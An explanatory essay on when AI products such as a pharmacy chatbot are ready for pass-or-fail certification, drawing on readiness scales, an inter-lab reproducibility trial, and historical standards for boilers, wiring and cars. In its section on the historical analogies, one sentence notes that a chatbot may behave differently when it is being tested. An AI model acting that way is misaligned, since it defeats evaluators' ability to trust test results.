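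An AI product, the test for it, and the labs that run the test can mature at different times. A lab may have an excellent test for a pharmacy's chatbot even though the company changes the chatbot every month. Or both may be sound, but no accredited lab exists to run the test. A changing product calls for short-lived certificates, a poor test calls for research, and a shortage of testers calls for training and money.

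*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the unsolved problems in its field into three kinds. In some cases experts disagree about the science, in others AI doesn't fit established methods of managing risk, and in others people agree on what to do but do it badly. Waiting may help resolve the scientific disagreements but not the poor implementation.

### Readiness levels

NASA introduced technology readiness levels to judge how close a technology is to dependable use. Level 1 means that someone has observed the basic principles, and level 9 means that the system has proved itself in operation. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, combine three adaptations of this scale to AI. These are some of their levels, with invented examples for the pharmacy:

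| Level | Evidence required | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Works in a testbed, usually on public benchmarks or simulated data | The model answers exam questions about medicines |
| 5 | Works on real, representative data | It answers questions from the chain's own log |
| 6 | Works as part of a larger system, shown to people outside the research team | Pharmacists try it with the leaflets and filters attached |
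| 7 | A prototype runs in the real setting | A few customers use it in a pilot |
| 8 | The complete system meets every requirement and, in regulated fields, has official certification | The chain is ready to launch it |
| 9 | Sustained use, with monitoring and a way to correct the model | It has run for a year, and staff track its errors |

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) wrote one of the adaptations, *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. They considered NASA's process overkill for most machine learning, but kept its formal reviews between levels and let projects move back down when a review finds a problem. They also rate a system at the level of its least ready part. If the pharmacy's model is at level 9 but the software that looks up leaflets is at level 4, the chatbot is at level 4.

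A readiness level depends on how broadly the rater defines the task. Vasquez and colleagues cite work for the European Commission that found only narrow applications of AI reach the high levels. The pharmacy's chatbot might be at level 9 for opening hours and level 5 for children's doses, so a single level for the whole chatbot would mean little.

A high level doesn't mean that a system is safe, either. In another study that Vasquez and colleagues cite, systems at level 9 on the ordinary scale scored as low as 1 on a scale that also covered risks specific to AI. Their own scale lowers a system's level if there is clear evidence of a problem with, for example, the legality of its data, but not if the developer discloses nothing about the data. That may be reasonable for sorting short project descriptions, the scale's intended use, but a certifier should require positive evidence.

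Regulators also can't use readiness levels to decide when to start certifying. In regulated fields a system needs a certificate to reach level 8, so a regulator that waited for level 8 before certifying anything would never start.

### Dominant designs

In 1978, William Abernathy and James Utterback described a different sign of maturity. Firms in a young industry compete with very different products. Eventually most of them adopt one combination of features, which Abernathy and Utterback called a dominant design. Firms then put more effort into making the product cheaply and less into reinventing it. Their examples of dominant designs included Ford's Model T and the DC-3 airliner.

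A dominant design makes standards easier to write because one test can cover nearly every product. But a dominant design is much easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. Utterback later found that the number of competing firms tends to peak around when a dominant design appears. The number of American carmakers peaked at about 75 in 1923, but nobody could have known that year that it was about to fall.

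The evidence on whether AI has matured is mixed. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, so the basic architecture has arguably settled, but the products are still changing. Many have gone from answering single questions to working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported in 2026 that, in one set of cybersecurity tests, the length of tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months. New abilities can bring new kinds of failure, even if the architecture stays the same.

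### Several labs testing the same model

The usual way to judge a measurement is to have several labs test the same item separately. Measurement specialists call agreement within one lab repeatability and agreement between labs reproducibility. A scale that shows the same wrong weight every morning is repeatable, but its readings won't match those of other scales.

Government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran a small trial of this kind in autumn 2024 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The last column below is a rough estimate, calculated from their scores, of how many points apart two such labs' results must be before a difference that large should occur only about 5% of the time. It equals 1.96 × √2 times the standard deviation between labs.

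| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Gap rarely exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 9.4 |
| School mathematics, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 2.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 13.1 |

With a pass mark of 95% for mathematics, the model would at first have passed in one country and failed in two. The institutes all used the same questions, so luck in choosing them can't explain the difference. They shared their code and traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their software picked out the final answer. After they fixed this, the model would still have narrowly failed in Britain. Three labs are too few to estimate the gaps reliably, and the true gaps could easily be half or twice as large.

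The reading scores, by contrast, differed because the American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. Nobody made a mistake, so debugging would not have helped. A standard would have to specify the instructions, or at least whether the test measures a model's best or ordinary performance.

Methods have improved since then. The network, which now has ten members and a new name, agreed on some basic principles, including that others should be able to repeat a test and that reports should include estimates of uncertainty (AI Security Institute, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, February 2026). NIST (2026) calls the consensus preliminary. In July the network completed its first guide for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice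 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agreeing on methods should make evaluators' results easier to compare. A second trial using the guide would show whether results do become easier to compare.

The biggest gap is in testing whole products. In February the members agreed that evaluators should test AI systems as well as models, but they did not agree on how to test systems. Singapore's institute has since published advice, but before anyone could certify the pharmacy's chatbot, labs would have to agree on a method and show that they all get the same results with it.

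### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for a product and its tests to mature before setting standards can be a mistake, for reasons David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people can't foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

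Collingridge recommended that regulators make decisions that are easy to reverse and monitor for mistakes so they find them soon, rather than always act early. A one-year certificate for one use of a chatbot fits this advice much better than a permanent licence for a model.

### Boilers, wiring and cars

The dates below are for the United States. They are approximate where use spread gradually.

| Technology | Wide use | First systematic tests | Binding standards |
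|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | On river steamboats by the 1820s | 1830s | 1852 for steamboats; from 1907 for factories, state by state |
| Electrical wiring | Half of homes by the mid-1920s | 1894 | Insurers' rules from 1881; a national code in 1897, which cities later wrote into law |
| Cars | One for every five people by the late 1920s | Crash tests in the 1930s | Federal safety standards from 1967–68 |

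In the 1830s some engineers blamed boiler explosions on mysterious gases. The federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, and its experiments ruled out several of these theories. In 1852 Congress required inspectors to test steamboat boilers every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure. Engineers had not yet agreed on how to build a boiler, and their national code did not appear until 1915. The test could come before the code because it closely resembled the failure people feared. Deaths fell in the following years, but the law also introduced licences for engineers and pilots, so the test alone did not cause the decline.

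Standards for electrical wiring arrived before most of its users. Insurers were paying for fires, so they had an immediate reason to set rules. Several American codes were competing by the mid-1890s, and the national code of 1897 replaced them while engineers were still changing the technology. Its editors have revised it regularly since. The code probably helped wiring mature, because it gave manufacturers a common target and homeowners a reason to trust the wiring.

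Cars had a settled basic design four decades before they had federal safety standards. By the mid-1960s about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, so the delay was hardly because the product was immature. Measurement was a problem, but people discovered that by trying to enforce a standard. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a rule on automatic crash protection because the regulator had not specified the test dummy well enough for different testers to get consistent results. The regulator then specified a better dummy, so in this case the binding rule led to the mature measurement.

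Standards can also freeze a technology too soon. American cars used standard sealed headlamps from 1940, and the rules barred lamps with replaceable bulbs until 1983, long after drivers in Europe had them. The boiler test avoided this problem because it specified a result rather than a design.

So standards did not simply follow maturity. For boilers and wiring they came early and helped the technology mature, while for cars they came late, mostly for political reasons. But three successful technologies are a small and favourable sample. Unlike a boiler, a chatbot may also behave differently when it is being tested, and its maker can change it overnight after it passes.

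### The case for waiting

The best-known statement of this case is *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024 by Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). It describes the science of evaluating AI as "too nascent" for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. A tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model may not have tried the right instructions or tools, and the institute thought it had a long way to go before it could claim to have found a model's full abilities. A certificate would treat the failure to find a dangerous ability as proof that the model lacks it.

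The institute still thought tests could check companies' claims, help the companies fix problems and inform governments. It also hoped to eventually define, before testing, which results would cross a danger threshold. Such a threshold is close to a pass mark, so the institute's objection to pass-or-fail standards was about timing.

As of early December 2026, the institute does not seem to have published a new verdict on certification. Its closest recent statement is *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October. The paper aims for shared practices that could later inform formal standards, and does not ask for mandatory requirements. It also says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. Testing methods and models have both improved since 2024, so certification may be no closer for the most capable models.

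This objection is much weaker for narrow questions of fact. To test whether a chatbot gives the right adult dose of paracetamol, a lab needs a good sample of customers' questions and a correct answer key, but it doesn't need to find the limits of what the model could do.

The British government has looked separately at the people and firms that check AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published in September, weighs several things that someone might certify:

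| What someone would certify | The government's view |
|---|---|
| Individual professionals | The best option in the near term, but an immediate regulated body "may be premature" |
| The processes testers use, such as a bias audit | Promising, but the market is not mature enough |
| Testing firms, through accreditation | The same, though a limited pilot had begun |
| AI products | Outside the roadmap's scope |

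The government worried that certifying a testing process would suggest that experts agreed when they did not, and would make it harder for testers to update their methods. It was also concerned about cost. Many firms stayed out of one international scheme for certifying the security of computer products because of the expense. Approval under that scheme took an average of six months to a year, and a chatbot could go through several versions in that time.

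It makes sense to start with people, because skilled testers will be useful whichever standard is eventually adopted. But a professional certificate also requires agreement on what a competent tester should know, and even a well-qualified tester will get bad results from a bad test. The government recognised part of this problem and asked a group of professional and standards bodies to work out the necessary skills first.

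*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues for moving faster. It proposes that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service then certify the firms that meet them. The article also shows that a certificate would achieve little without access to models, which the institute can't compel companies to share. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute didn't regain access for 17 days.

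### The case against waiting

Hassabis's plan to start with voluntary tests and make them binding once they have proved effective is meant to avoid both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. Testing labs can discover flaws like those in the 2024 trial before a bad score keeps a product off the market. But it is hard to decide what counts as proof. Labs need access to models to show that a test works, and developers control that access, so a developer that dislikes binding rules can delay them by cooperating slowly. Meanwhile, its products gain users and become harder to change. The timetable Bengio requests would address part of this problem. It could also include consequences for refusing access, such as making the tests binding on a fixed date anyway.

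In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi (formerly NIST's chief AI adviser) and Duffy accept that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, but argue that this should shape the design of a standards body rather than delay its creation. A certificate for one model on one day is of little use if the model soon changes, so they would certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring. They would also have the body state plainly that its early findings are provisional.

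This is consistent with the British roadmap, which considers process certification premature, because the roadmap is about testers' processes and Nguyen and colleagues mean developers' processes. A lab could already check some developers' processes. For example, a standard could require the pharmacy to have a pharmacist review 200 random answers a week and to switch the chatbot off within a day of finding a dangerous error. Two auditors would probably agree on whether the pharmacy did this. The certificate would show that the company was likely to notice frequent errors, but not that errors were rare. In a week's 200 answers, the reviewer would have only about an 18% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

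A more radical argument is that general-purpose AI will never settle, so waiting for it to mature before setting pass-or-fail standards would mean never setting them. OpenAI partly supports this view in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI wants to work towards such cases, but says it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

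That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon certify a whole general-purpose model as safe, but it is a weaker objection to standards for particular uses. Electricity is also a general-purpose technology, and people are still finding new uses for it, but testers have certified individual products such as cables and sockets for more than a century.

### Five conditions for one narrow use

A lab or regulator could therefore ask whether one use is ready for a pass mark. For the pharmacy, the use might be "questions from adults about doses of non-prescription medicines", with a pass mark of 95%. The use would be ready only if five conditions held.

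1. **Repeatability.** The same lab tests the same version twice and almost always reaches the same verdict.
2. **Agreement between labs.** Several labs reach the same verdict using only the written standard, without helping one another.
3. **Prediction of errors in use.** Chatbots with better scores make fewer mistakes with real customers.
4. **A result that outlasts the update cycle.** A chatbot that passes usually still passes after its next update.
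5. **Known failure modes.** Most new errors are of kinds that the test already covers.

The first two are easy to check. Five labs could each test the same six chatbots twice, including some that score close to the pass mark, since even a crude test can separate an excellent chatbot from a terrible one. If the labs disagree about the chatbots close to the mark, the standard can require more questions or set a range of scores that count as neither a pass nor a fail.

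Testing whether scores predict errors in real use takes longer, because someone has to record those errors. The pharmacy could have pharmacists check a random sample of each chatbot's conversations without seeing its score, then compare the ranking by errors with the ranking by score. Six chatbots would give only a rough answer. But if the chatbot with the best score made the most mistakes with customers, the standard would clearly not be ready.

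To check the fourth condition, the lab can retest the model after each update. Even if ten updates in a row pass, the true share of updates that cause a failure could be as high as 26%. After thirty passes in a row, that limit falls to about 10%. If many updates fail, the lab can still issue certificates that expire at the next update, as long as it can retest within a day or two.

A simple estimate for the fifth condition comes from work by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The lab sorts the errors from real use into kinds and counts the kinds that have appeared exactly once. That number, divided by the total number of errors, is roughly the chance that the next error will be of a new kind. If pharmacists have recorded 200 errors and 6 kinds have appeared only once, the chance is about 3%. With 50 such kinds, it is about 25%, and the test probably misses much of what goes wrong.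 The estimate depends on how finely the lab divides the errors, so the lab should fix the categories before counting.

The first three conditions are essential, because without them a pass is weak evidence about the product. Certificates that expire quickly and prompt reporting of errors can partly make up for failing the other two. Even if all five are met, institutions still have to be built, above all accredited labs and a rule on who pays if a certified chatbot harms someone. One answer comes from boiler inspection, where the Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, insured the boilers it inspected and so lost money when it passed a bad one.

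### Voting information and data licensing

A certificate might cover a narrow claim, such as that a chatbot gives correct information about how, when and where to vote, or that a developer had permission to use all of a model's training data.

| Condition | Voting information | Data licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Not shown, but easy to check | Not shown, but easy to check |
| Agreement between labs | Partly met | Not shown |
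| Prediction of errors in use | Not shown | Not shown |
| Outlasts updates | Not met for long certificates | Met for a model that no longer changes |
| Known failure modes | Largely met for single questions | Largely met, but reviewers can easily miss some |

Voting rules are a good subject for a standard because official sources give the right answers. ChatGPT made fewer errors than Claude in all three tests before the 2026 midterms. But the tests used different questions and sometimes different versions, so they weren't a trial in which several labs test the same item. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked each question only once, so its test can't show whether the results are repeatable. The common errors, such as outdated deadlines and missing exceptions, are well known for single questions, though less so for long conversations.

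The largest gap in the evidence is that no study seems to show that people who use a higher-scoring chatbot are less likely to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. A higher score may not change these outcomes, because some voters check the official website anyway and others may misread a correct answer. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute published a large study of how people use chatbots for political information, and similar work on voting rules could help fill the gap.

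The update problem is easier to manage here than for most uses because an election has a fixed date. Labs could test chatbots in the month before the vote, retest them every week, and let every certificate expire on election day. Before the next election, they could also run the missing trial, in which several labs put the same few hundred questions to the same products in the same week. Until then, labs can justify publishing a score with its margin of error, but not awarding a seal that certifies a chatbot as reliable for voters.

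Data licensing is almost the opposite. A model's training data no longer changes once training is finished, so a correct certificate can last until the developer trains the model further or a licence turns out to be invalid. The likely failures, such as mislabelled datasets and undisclosed sources, are also familiar, though reviewers who read only the developer's documents will usually miss an undisclosed source.

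Fairly Trained already issues a pass-or-fail certificate for this use. Giving the same 20 applications to two reviewers who don't know each other's decisions would be a simple test of its consistency. Adding a few invented applications with hidden faults, such as a contract that allows streaming but not training, would make the test harder. To test prediction, the certifier could count the unlicensed sources that come to light after certification through a lawsuit, a leak or an inspection, since these are the nearest equivalent to errors in use. A low count would be weak evidence if nobody was looking for such sources, so the certifier would need to inspect the data of a random sample of the models it had passed.

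A lab with full access could probably meet all five conditions soon for a small music model trained on a few catalogues. For a general chatbot trained on billions of web pages, the lab could certify that the developer held valid licences for the sources it listed, but not yet that the list was complete.
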